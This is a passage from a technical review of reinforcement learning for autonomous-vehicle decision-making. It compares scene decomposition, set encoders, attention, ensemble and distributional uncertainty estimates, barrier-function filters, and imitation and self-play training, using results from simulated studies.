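| One car going straight | Noisy | All policies took similar times; plain learning collided more often than the rule with belief networks |
| One car, initially behind an obstacle | Noisy, blocked view | Belief networks reduced the rule's collisions; the full system had none |
| A car that yields to a pedestrian | Perfect | Plain learning was fastest but had the most collisions |
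| A car turning left that yields if the ego vehicle pulls out | Perfect | Plain learning was fastest but had the most collisions |
| A steady flow of cars and pedestrians | Noisy, blocked view | Learned policies were about twice as fast as the rules; the full system was about as fast as plain learning and much safer |

Neither policy with the filter had a collision, so in the busy scenario, where new road users appeared with probability 0.1 at each step, the rule with the filter was as safe as the full system but about half as fast. In one example run, the ego vehicle pulled out when no approaching car was a threat, waited in the middle of the intersection for two pedestrians to cross, then drove on.

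The experiment provides much less evidence about scene decomposition itself. The plain learned policy also used decomposition, so the busy scenario compares learning with a hand-written rule and does not test the effect of dividing the scene. The other four scenarios contain at most one car and one pedestrian. Bouton and colleagues designed two of them to show the benefit of scoring a car and a pedestrian jointly, but no policy scored them separately, so the benefit could not be measured. The crosswalk study provides better evidence for decomposition, although it involved only pedestrians.

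### When two safe answers make a crash

Suppose the ego vehicle must decide whether to enter a junction. A pedestrian is about to step onto the crosswalk at the exit, and a car is approaching from the side. The vehicle can avoid the pedestrian only by stopping inside the junction, but it can avoid the car only by clearing the junction quickly.

| After entering | Pedestrian alone | Car alone | Both present |
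|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before the crosswalk | Safe | Collision | Collision |
| Accelerate through | Collision | Safe | Collision |
| Best choice available | Safe | Safe | Collision |

If the program scores the two road users separately, entering gets a perfect score against each, so the minimum of the two scores is also perfect. But each score assumes a different next move, and the vehicle can make only one. Bouton and colleagues noted in the crosswalk study that the solution to each small problem assumes the vehicle will follow that problem's own policy, whatever other road users do.

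The filter in the companion study, by Bouton and colleagues, has this flaw because it tests the car and the pedestrian separately. The 2019 decomposition handles this case correctly, since one of its groups contains both, but it can still fail when there are two cars. When the ego vehicle turns left out of the side road, cars from the left use the near lane and cars from the right use the far lane. Once it has pulled out, it might be able to avoid the car from the right only by stopping in the near lane, and the car from the left only by leaving that lane. No group contains two cars, so the filter permits pulling out, and a moment later no safe action remains.

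One remedy is to consider more road users together, but with two cars and one pedestrian, the grid would have about 18.6 billion states, 793 times as many as before. Scoring every road user against the same future plan needs less computation. If the plan is to pull out and keep accelerating, it leads to a collision with the car from the right, and taking the minimum score correctly rejects it. A fixed trajectory can be checked against one road user at a time, because a trajectory that avoids each of them avoids them all. The braking-set filter of Krasowski and colleagues works this way, since it requires a single emergency manoeuvre to avoid every vehicle. The drawback is extra caution, because the program rejects an action whenever the chosen plan fails, even if a different plan would have worked.

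### Too much caution in a crowd

Bouton and colleagues warn that taking the minimum could be overly conservative in crowded scenes. One reason is that the lowest of many imperfect scores is likely to be too low. If each group had an independent 2% chance of wrongly blocking a safe action, 12 groups would block it 22% of the time and 35 groups 51% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because the same car appears in many groups, but adding groups still tends to block more safe actions.

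Small groups also leave out how road users restrict each other's movement. Suppose a driver on the main street stops to let the ego vehicle turn, and a second car is coming up behind. The stopped car blocks the second car, but the second car's group doesn't include it. The model therefore allows the second car to continue into the junction at full speed, and the filter may keep the ego vehicle waiting to avoid a collision that cannot happen.

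Something similar can happen when a car is about to stop for a pedestrian. In the group that contains both, the model predicts that the car will yield, so going looks safe. The same car also appears in a group with the "absent" pedestrian, where it is much less likely to yield and going looks dangerous. Taking the minimum keeps the lower score. The ego vehicle can still go once the car has visibly slowed, because the lower speed appears in every group, but this is later than joint scoring was meant to allow.

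### Networks that take in every road user

Instead of dividing the scene, designers can build a network that accepts any number of road users. A plain list of positions and speeds is a poor input for such a network because its length varies and the same scene gives a different input if the cars are listed in another order. Fourteen cars can be listed in about 87 billion orders, and the network would have to learn that they all describe the same scene.

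Set encoders solve both problems. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, pass each vehicle's data x_j through the same small network φ, add up the outputs, and pass the total through a second network ρ:

$$\Psi(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_j \phi(x_j)\Big)$$

The sum of the vehicles' learned features has the same length however many vehicles there are, and their order doesn't matter. Unlike adding up Q-values, this combines features rather than scores for actions, so the later layers can learn how combinations of vehicles matter.

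Huegle and colleagues tested the method for lane changes on a simulated one-kilometre ring road with three lanes. They compared it with a fixed list of up to 20 vehicles and with a grid, which divides the road into cells and marks the occupied ones. They trained each network once on ordinary traffic and once on data with at most six vehicles in range. Higher scores mean the vehicle stayed closer to its desired speed.

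| Network | 30 vehicles: all data → at most six | 90 vehicles: all data → at most six |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 201.6 → 187.3 | 121.2 → 113.4 |
| Grid | 203.2 → 179.6 | 123.9 → 106.6 |
| Set encoder | 215.5 → 213.9 | 126.7 → 117.1 |

The set encoder had the highest score in every column, and with 30 vehicles on the road, the restricted training lowered its score by less than 1%. That test was easier than it looks, because the sensors covered 80 metres in each direction, or 16% of the ring, so about five vehicles would be in range at a time, within the training limit of six. With 90 vehicles, about 14 would be in range. The set encoder still coped best with this traffic, which it had seen little of, but it lost 8%, slightly more than the fixed list. A separate safety module prevented collisions, so the scores don't measure crash rates.

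City streets have more than one kind of road user. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses a different φ for each type of object and adds the outputs. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) has one encoder for visible vehicles and another for "ghost" vehicles that might be hidden at a merge or crossing. This is similar to how Bouton and colleagues add an absent car to their groups.

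### Attention and transformers

A set encoder adds up its vehicles with equal weight, and φ has to make the unimportant ones small. An attention network calculates the weights from the scene. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, compute a "query" vector q from the ego vehicle's state, and a "key" vector k_i and a "value" vector v_i for every vehicle i, including the ego vehicle itself. The weights and the output are

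$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where d is the length of the key vectors. Suppose the scaled match between query and key is 3 for an approaching car, 0 for the ego vehicle and −1 for a car that is driving away. The exponentials are 20.1, 1 and 0.37, so the weights are about 94%, 5% and 2%. Training shapes the queries and keys so that vehicles that matter for the decision get large weights.

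Leurent and Mercat compared attention, list and grid policies on a left turn at a simulated four-way intersection with up to 15 vehicles. They trained each of the three similarly sized networks 120 times from different random starting points. The list policy learned to accelerate and crashed often. The grid policy learned to brake but went only when the intersection was completely clear, which Leurent and Mercat identify as the freezing robot problem. The attention policy learned to use gaps in the traffic and earned the most reward. Excessive caution can therefore arise even without scene decomposition, when a network receives the whole scene in an unsuitable form.

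The weights also offer a partial view of what drives a decision. In one run, the attention policy gave a large weight to an oncoming car whose destination was unclear. When the car began to turn right, the weight fell and the ego vehicle set off immediately. *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (2022) shows similar shifts at intersections and roundabouts. *Multi-task Safe Reinforcement Learning for Navigating Intersections in Dense Traffic* (2022) gives interpretability as a reason for using attention. But a large weight shows only that a car influenced the output, not whether the network predicted that the car would yield or keep going, which an engineer would want to know after a crash.

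Transformers stack several layers of attention. In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Transformer-based Scene Representation Learning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2022) give a transformer the recent movements of up to five neighbouring vehicles and the routes that each vehicle might take. During training, the system also learns to predict how its encoding of the scene will change over the next few steps. They tested the system in dense simulated traffic, with 50 runs per scenario.

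| Method | Left turn: success, collisions | Hardest roundabout: success, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 2%, 54% | 0%, 100% |
| PPO with images | 36%, 50% | 38%, 50% |
| Soft actor-critic with a recurrent network | 68%, 28% | 46%, 48% |
| Soft actor-critic with augmented images | 78%, 20% | 68%, 30% |
| Transformer | 94%, 4% | 76%, 24% |

The transformer did best, but its 4% collision rate comes from two collisions in 50 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. On the roundabout, it crashed in almost a quarter of runs.

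Much of the improvement seems to come from information about the routes other cars could take, which mattered more here than the choice of architecture. Without the prediction task, the transformer completed 88% of left turns. When Liu and colleagues also removed every candidate route, it completed 56%, while the recurrent network, which had the route information, completed 68%.

A whole-scene network also does not automatically model how other road users affect each other. Liu and colleagues assume that neighbouring vehicles do not interact with each other, and Leurent and Mercat's attention layer relates each vehicle only to the ego vehicle. Later layers might still learn some of these effects from the combined features, but neither design ensures this. Grouping one car with one pedestrian represents their interaction explicitly.

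### Where decomposition is still useful

A whole-scene network now looks like the better starting point for choosing among permitted actions. It can learn from scenes in which two cars together leave no way out, and it needs one calculation instead of one per group. The evidence is indirect, however, because none of the encoder experiments, which date from 2019 to 2022, tested an encoder against the grouping method of Bouton and colleagues. The comparisons with reported results also involved only vehicles, no pedestrians.

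An encoder estimates values from experience, so it does not simplify the action filter's calculation of a safety probability from a traffic model. That calculation still has to cover every state, which is already impractical with two cars and two pedestrians. A learned estimate of this probability could cover a crowded scene, but any guarantee would then depend on the estimate's accuracy.

Training can also keep road users apart without dividing the scene, as Lian and colleagues do with separate collision limits for a single policy.

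For a crowded junction, the most promising arrangement is probably a network that processes the whole scene and proposes an action, and a filter that checks that action and one fixed emergency manoeuvre against each road user in turn. The amount of checking grows in proportion to the number of road users. Because every check uses the same action and manoeuvre, the filter cannot approve an action by relying on one plan to avoid a car and an incompatible plan to avoid a pedestrian. The filter still needs sound assumptions about how each road user may move, and it will sometimes make the vehicle wait when a more flexible plan would have got it across.

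## Measuring the policy's own uncertainty and acting on it

A Q-network returns a value for every action in any scene, including scenes unlike those it was trained on. A policy trained among cars driving at 15 m/s or less still picks the action with the largest value when it encounters a car driving at 23 m/s, and the values don't show that they are unreliable. Several methods add a measure of uncertainty, which the vehicle can use to tighten its action filter or switch to a simpler fallback.

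Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data. For example, the policy misjudges the fast car because it has had too little practice with fast cars, and training with them would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. A car that slows down near the junction may be about to turn off, or it may continue across the ego vehicle's path. If half of such drivers turn off and half continue, more data will only confirm that split.

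### Ten networks with fixed random priors

A common way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train several Q-networks and see how much their value estimates differ. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) introduced the version most used in this area.

The program first creates K networks with different random weights, often ten. Each network has its own memory, and each new step of experience enters each memory with a probability of 0.5, so the networks train on different samples. The program then pairs each network f with a second network p of the same shape, called the prior, whose random weights never change. The Q-value from pair k is

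$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

where β sets the strength of the prior. Training adjusts only f, so that the sum matches the usual Q-learning target. After training, the vehicle takes the action with the highest average Q-value and uses the spread of the K values as its measure of uncertainty.

Suppose the correct value in a familiar state is 0.8 and β is 1. If one prior outputs 0.3, the trained network paired with it learns to output 0.5. If another prior outputs −0.2, its trained network learns to output 1.0. Both sums are 0.8. In an unfamiliar state, where the trained networks have no data, the priors might output −0.4 and 0.5, and the trained networks might output 0.6 and 0.9. The sums then differ, at 0.2 and 1.4.

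Without random priors, networks trained on different samples can still make the same prediction about unfamiliar states. Osband and colleagues give the example of a learner that has never received a reward. All its networks may predict zero even for states it has never visited, and their agreement would look like certainty. Random priors make such agreement unlikely. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the method is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference, but there is no such proof for deep networks.

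### Tests on a motorway and at an intersection

Osband and colleagues wanted better exploration during training. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) used the disagreement among the ten Q-values after training to decide when to trust the policy. They measured it by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the Q-values divided by their mean.

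The vehicle was a simulated truck on a three-lane, one-way motorway, among cars with desired speeds of 15 to 35 m/s. After training, the coefficient for the chosen action settled at about 0.01 in ordinary test runs, so Hoel and colleagues set the limit at 0.02. The truck could not take an action whose coefficient was above the limit. If every action's coefficient was too high, the truck stayed in its lane and braked at 4 m/s².

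In the training conditions, the trained ensemble completed all 100 test runs without a collision, even without the limit. For other conditions, the study reports individual cases instead of collision rates. In one, a car had stopped in the truck's lane, and an ordinary deep Q-network braked too late and hit it. The ensemble also valued keeping speed most highly, but the coefficient passed the limit as soon as the car came within sensor range, at 200 metres. The truck needs about 78 metres to stop from 25 m/s, so it had plenty of room.

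In another case, a car came up from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s as the truck was about to overtake. The coefficient was just over 0.025 for changing lanes and about 0.015 for braking gently, so the truck braked gently and changed lanes after the car had passed. With a limit of 0.03, it might have pulled out in front of the car. Oncoming traffic was much easier to detect, with coefficients above 0.2.

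Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, applied the method to crossings with up to four other cars. The coefficient averaged 0.04 in test runs and its 99th percentile was 0.15, so they set the limit at 0.2. The fallback was to give way, with the limit on acceleration and braking raised from 5 to 10 m/s², roughly the most a car can achieve on a dry road.

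Under the training conditions, the ensemble occasionally had collisions, and applying the limit removed all of them. When other cars drove at up to 20 m/s, instead of the 8 to 12 m/s used in training, the limit removed most collisions. The absence of collisions under the training conditions is weak evidence, because 100 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Hoel and colleagues also appear to have chosen the limit using the same 100 test runs.

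Another problem with the coefficient of variation is that it rises as the mean Q-value approaches zero. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the coefficient is 0.06 at a mean of 0.9 but 0.5 at a mean of 0.1. At the intersection, where a crash earned −1 and reaching the goal earned 1, a well-understood but dangerous state could therefore look unfamiliar. That would still make the car cautious, but it would mislead an engineer searching for gaps in the training data.

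### Learning the whole range of outcomes

Ensemble disagreement doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty. Ten networks may agree exactly that an action is worth 0.7 on average, even if one attempt in ten ends in a crash. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return, the total discounted reward, instead of only its mean.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the network an additional input τ between 0 and 1 and trains it to output the corresponding quantile of the return, Z_τ. For τ = 0.1, this is the value that the return falls below 10% of the time. At this τ, training penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, which pushes the estimate down towards the 10% point.

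The policy can then choose by the bad outcomes alone. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst share α of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} Z_\tau \, d\tau$$

Here is a made-up example with ten equally likely outcomes for each of two actions, listed from worst to best.

| Action | Ten outcomes | Mean | Mean of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | −1, then 0.9 nine times | 0.71 | −0.05 |
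| Wait for a larger gap | 0.5, 0.6, then 0.7 eight times | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Going has the better average, so ordinary Q-learning would choose it and crash in one turn out of ten. With α = 0.2, going scores −0.05 and waiting scores 0.55, so the policy waits. The two actions tie at α = 0.8, and waiting is better for any smaller α.

CVaR helps much less with very rare crashes. A crash that happens once in 10,000 turns makes up 0.01% of all outcomes and 0.04% of the worst quarter. CVaR with α = 0.25 therefore gives it four times the weight it has in the average, which is roughly equivalent to making the collision penalty four times larger. Choosing by CVaR does not replace a limit on the probability of a collision.

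### Estimating both kinds of uncertainty together

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) combines ten quantile networks with ten random priors. Averaging each network's quantiles gives its Q-value, and the variance of these ten Q-values measures epistemic uncertainty. Averaging the networks' outputs at each quantile gives one distribution, whose variance measures aleatoric uncertainty.

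In the simulation, crossing earned a reward of 10 and a collision earned −10. Suppose, ignoring the discount, that all ten networks predict a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of −10. Each network's mean is 8, so the epistemic variance is 0 and the aleatoric variance is 36. If five networks instead predict 10 with certainty and the other five predict −10 with certainty, the epistemic variance is 100 and the aleatoric variance is 0.

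The ego vehicle was a 12-metre truck that had to yield at an intersection with a partly blocked view. The crossing cars ignored the truck, which made collisions more frequent and differences between policies easier to measure. In light traffic, a quantile network that maximized the average return drove through at full speed and crashed in 10.8% of runs. A network trained on the worst half of outcomes slowed down and crashed in 0.1%, but took an average of 24.0 seconds to cross, compared with 15.8 seconds for the first network.

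In dense traffic, Hoel and colleagues also set limits on the standard deviations. When a standard deviation exceeded its limit, the truck stopped before the intersection if it still could. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,000 runs.

| Policy | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Quantile network, average outcome | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
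| Quantile network, worst half | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| Quantile network, worst tenth | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| Ensemble, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble, aleatoric limit 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble, aleatoric limit 1.5 and epistemic limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| Ensemble, aleatoric limit 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Adding the epistemic limit removed the remaining collisions and added less than two seconds, whereas tightening the aleatoric limit alone added about 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks' estimates for them still differ. However, all the policies were tested on the same 1,000 runs, so the zero-collision results are weaker evidence than 5,000 independent runs would give.

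They then raised the top speed of the crossing cars from 15 to 25 m/s. Without a limit on epistemic uncertainty, collisions increased sharply. With a strict limit, the ensemble that used random priors without quantiles had almost no collisions, but more of its runs timed out because the truck never crossed.

An engineer can adjust these limits after training, but changing α requires retraining because the learned returns assume that the vehicle will keep following the policy it trained with. For example, if a policy was trained on average returns, its estimated return from edging forward may include the risk of then taking a small gap. A cautious policy would decline that gap, so the estimate makes edging forward look worse than it would be under the cautious policy.

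### RUDC, a filter that follows the uncertainty

A hard limit on uncertainty makes the vehicle switch abruptly between fully trusting its policy and using a fallback. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (RUDC), a September 2026 preprint, describes a gradual alternative for intersections without signals. Its researchers, mostly at Tongji University in Shanghai, have tested the method only in simulation.

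RUDC has five critics, networks that estimate the return distribution of the policy's actions, each with a random prior. A separate network chooses acceleration and steering, and training maximizes the average of the critics' CVaR for the worst 25% of outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is the standard deviation of the five CVaR estimates. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the variance within each critic's worst quarter. The system combines the two into a total, σ, which controls the strictness of a control barrier function:

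$$\Delta h + \hat{w} + \delta(\sigma) \ge -c\,h$$

Here h is positive when the vehicle is safe, Δh is the predicted change in h over one step, c is a positive constant, and ŵ is a learned correction for errors in that prediction. When σ is below its 95th percentile, the slack δ is positive and loosens the rule. Above that point δ is negative and tightens the rule, and beyond the 97.5th percentile the rule tightens twice as fast.

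The table shows results from two tasks, one with random destinations in normal traffic and one with left turns in denser traffic. Each cell gives the rates of success, violations and freezing, averaged over three training runs. Violations include collisions and breaches of traffic rules, and a vehicle counts as frozen if it runs out of time.

| Method | Random destination | Dense left turn |
|---|---|---|
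| Soft actor-critic | 75.4%, 21.1%, 3.5% | 61.3%, 35.3%, 3.3% |
| Lagrangian version | 74.5%, 12.4%, 13.1% | 67.8%, 23.1%, 9.4% |
| Distributional version | 80.8%, 14.6%, 4.6% | 71.3%, 21.6%, 7.1% |
| Feasible Actor Critic | 64.4%, 13.6%, 22.1% | 56.1%, 22.3%, 21.6% |
| Recovery RL (switches to a recovery policy when risk is high) | 43.0%, 15.0%, 42.0% | 36.9%, 15.8%, 47.3% |
| Safety layer with a linear cost model | 77.3%, 22.5%, 0.2% | 63.3%, 36.1%, 0.6% |
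| Safety layer with repeated corrections | 88.5%, 11.5%, 0.0% | 81.6%, 16.5%, 1.9% |
| RUDC | 92.3%, 4.5%, 3.2% | 86.3%, 7.9%, 5.8% |
| RUDC without the barrier | 89.4%, 10.1%, 0.1% | 83.3%, 15.5%, 1.2% |
| Barrier with fixed strictness | 9.2%, 4.6%, 86.2% | 8.5%, 3.4%, 88.1% |

These results are for one of two barrier formulas, and the other gave similar figures. RUDC had the highest success rate and the fewest violations of any complete method. Part of the improvement may come from driving more slowly, since RUDC averaged 6.7 m/s in the dense left turn, compared with 8.4 m/s for the best baseline. A violation rate of 7.9%, about one turn in 13, is still far too high for real streets.

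The ablations show that the barrier roughly halved violations, but not that varying its strictness with uncertainty prevented freezing. RUDC loosens the barrier most of the time, so a barrier loosened by a constant amount might have done nearly as well, but the study did not test one. The fixed barrier was also a weak comparison because, for at least one of the formulas, the researchers chose the settings with the fewest violations, which favours a vehicle that hardly moves.

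Loosening the constraint also weakens a barrier function's usual guarantee. If the slack is constant and positive and the prediction is accurate, h can fall below zero, as far as −δ/c. The vehicle may therefore enter the region marked as unsafe when its critics agree, and its safety then depends on the critics' estimates being correct and on the extra distance built into h.

The preprint also describes one run in which three crashed cars blocked the intersection. Uncertainty rose sharply, and the vehicle braked, drove slowly around the cars, and sped up again after passing them. Computation averaged about 22 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, fast enough for ten decisions a second.

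### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement among the networks reveals only errors they don't share. The policies in the studies by Hoel and colleagues receive the positions and speeds of vehicles but no information about the road surface. A truck needs much more distance to stop on a wet road, but the networks receive the same inputs as on a dry one, so their disagreement doesn't increase, and adding more networks would not change that.

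All ten networks can learn the same error from the simulator. If every simulated driver yields to a turning car, they will all learn that drivers yield. Sharing parts of the network adds another common source of error. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses several output heads on one shared encoder and, in one version, measures the spread of their CVaR estimates. Sharing the encoder takes less computation than using separate networks, but no head can recover a detail that the encoder discards.

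An ensemble can perform well in familiar traffic and still fail to detect unfamiliar traffic. In the 2021 study, the number of networks and the strength of the priors made little difference under the training conditions, but ensembles with too few networks or too weak a prior often failed to detect the danger from faster cars. An engineer who tuned these settings only under the training conditions could have chosen an ensemble that missed this danger.

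A lower threshold catches more of these cases but causes more false alarms. At the intersection, the policy made four decisions a second. A threshold at the 99th percentile would have flagged one ordinary decision in a hundred, or one every 25 seconds on average. Hoel and colleagues set the threshold higher and left a more systematic method for choosing it to future work.

### When the fallback is the danger

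Hoel and colleagues point out that a truck that always stopped when uncertain could end up standing in the intersection and cause more collisions. In their 2021 study, the fallback therefore stops the truck only if it can stop before the intersection, and otherwise follows the policy's choice. If the uncertainty rises too late for the truck to stop in time, it still follows a policy that the system has just classed as unreliable.

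The braking fallback can also cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it are travelling at 14 m/s, the ego vehicle brakes hard, and the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The car behind needs a gap of at least 14 × 1.5 = 21 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is only 15 metres, the fallback causes a crash, perhaps in response to a false alarm.

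The fallback should pass the same safety check as any other action, and the vehicle needs more than one fallback to choose from. It can stop before a junction, but once in the middle it may have to keep going. The uncertainty warning must also come early enough for at least one fallback to work.

### Checking calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the policy fails. Of the situations in which the system estimates a 2% chance of failure, about 2% should end in failure. The spread of an ensemble is not a probability, so engineers first have to convert it into one, using runs in which the policy drives without its fallback.

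*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) compared uncertainty with failure rates across about 113,000 simulated drives. It measured uncertainty with dropout, a method that involves switching off random parts of a single network and recording how much the output varies. The vehicle collided, left the road or failed to finish in 1.01% of drives in the tenth with the lowest uncertainty and 14.96% in the tenth with the highest.

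The study then used 1,000 training maps to fit a curve that converts uncertainty into a probability of failure, and tested the curve on 10,000 held-out maps. Predicted and actual failure rates differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. That is a good result for finding difficult scenes, but an average can hide errors where failures are rare. In the safest tenth of drives, a gap of that size would exceed the failure rate. To support a claimed risk of one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

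Dropout is also a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the training data does not change the spread dropout produces, although more real observations should reduce a learner's uncertainty.

Uncertainty estimates that are well calibrated on new maps may still be poorly calibrated for new kinds of behaviour. A stricter test would leave whole categories out of training, such as speeding cars or blocked lanes, and then measure how many failures the system flags in time. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on electricity grids, finds held-out states where the policy does clearly worse than a reference policy, then sets the threshold for flagging so that it catches a chosen share of them. This way of setting the threshold would also suit driving.

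For the left turn, engineers could require the threshold to catch 99% of held-out collisions early enough for the vehicle to stop safely, and report how often it interrupts a turn that would have gone well. They should then repeat the test on a category of danger not used to set the threshold. If the share of collisions caught drops sharply, the threshold works mainly for known dangers.

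## Training and repairing policies for city-wide driving

The left-turn policy of Bouton and colleagues chooses among four accelerations on one fixed path, and a filter checks each choice against a table of safety probabilities. A city-wide policy must also steer, follow a route, obey signals and handle any number of road users. Nobody can compute a safety table for a whole city, so the policy's safety depends much more on which behavior is rewarded and which situations come up in training.

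### Adding a reward to human driving

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on human driving and on a reward at the same time. Most of these researchers worked at Waymo. Their policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the usual expected reward. The right-hand term, weighted by λ, grows when the policy π gives a higher probability to what human drivers did in the recordings D. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but in situations that no recorded driver encountered, the policy learns mainly from the reward.

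The policy learns ordinary driving habits through imitation, so the reward covers only safety. It is negative when the ego vehicle comes within 1 metre of another road user or the road's edge. For example, passing a parked car at 0.4 metres gives a reward of −0.6 at every step. This graded penalty led to fewer failures than a reward of −1 for a collision or road departure.

The discount factor was only 0.92. If the policy acts at the recordings' rate of 15 times a second, a penalty two seconds away is discounted to about 8% of its full value. The policy therefore probably learns last-moment avoidance from the reward and has to learn to slow down early from the human drivers.

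The researchers cut the recordings, which covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, into 10-second segments and used 6.4 million of them for training. In the simulator, other road users repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the ego vehicle. A classifier rated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss, and all methods did best when trained on the riskiest 10%. The table gives the share of test segments in which these policies collided or left the road. Closed-loop imitation lets the policy drive in the simulator and trains it to resemble the recordings over the whole drive.

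| Policy | Hardest 1% of segments | All segments | Progress relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation, but it did slightly worse across all segments combined. It also covered less distance, but slower driving can't explain the whole gain, because reinforcement learning alone covered even less distance and failed more often.

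Lu and colleagues also classified 40 failures each of the combined policy and closed-loop imitation. The combined policy clipped objects 8 times and left the road twice, compared with 16 and 8 times for imitation. But it caused 7 collisions by moving into another lane, while imitation caused none. In another 15 cases, compared with 6 for imitation, a replayed road user hit the ego vehicle because it was no longer where the recorded vehicle had been, though a real driver might have braked.

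### Training with copies of the same policy

In self-play, copies of the policy also control the other road users, so all of them react to one another and become more skilled as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy this way without human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on altered versions of eight artificial maps.

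Each road user earns reward for reaching its goals and keeping to its lane, and loses reward for collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and harsh acceleration. The simulator randomly varies the weights of these rewards and penalties, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. The policy receives its own reward weights but not those of others, so it has to learn to drive among road users whose caution it can't observe.

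A full training run simulates 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It costs under $8,000, or less than $5 per million kilometres. An event that occurs once in a million kilometres would come up about 1,600 times, giving the learner more examples of rare accidents. Most driving is still uneventful, so the program discards up to 80% of its samples, choosing those whose outcomes the value network already predicted well.

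Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recorded traffic. Without further training, it beat the previous best result on all three. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and blamed the policy for none in nuPlan and five in Waymax. In most of the others, a road user overlapped the ego vehicle at the start or a simulated driver swerved into it. The Waymax collision rate is 0.42% if every collision counts, or about 0.01% if the researchers' own judgement of fault is right.

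In a separate test, the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents on average. For comparison, the researchers note that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. However, every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, with its weights set to prioritize safety, and the simulator added less noise to the vehicles' movements than in training. The result shows how well cautious copies avoid each other and is a poor guide to driving among people. The study also left out most of the perception system, and the researchers acknowledge that the policy must transfer to real vehicles before anyone can make claims about real roads.

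The Gigaflow policy needed very large-scale training to learn some skills. In a test with closed roads, it reliably merged three streams of traffic only at the end of the full training run. A high benchmark score requires much less training. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on nuPlan with about a thousandth of the experience used to train the Gigaflow policy, which scored 93.8.

### When the other driver is not a copy

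Copies of one policy can avoid colliding with each other by following a convention that no human driver shares. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found such a convention in policies they trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. They built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The car on the side road had to give way at a marked line.

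There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the give-way line from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. Training had included no reward for giving way at these lines, and the copies of the policy did not need one, because any shared habit about who goes first prevents a crash. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first, and could hit a policy-driven car that pulled out as if the human would yield. *SPACeR* (2025) lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

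A small amount of human data may correct much of this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first used behaviour cloning to train a reference policy τ on recorded driving. They then trained a new policy π by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The training loss, which the program minimizes, includes a penalty for differing from the reference policy:

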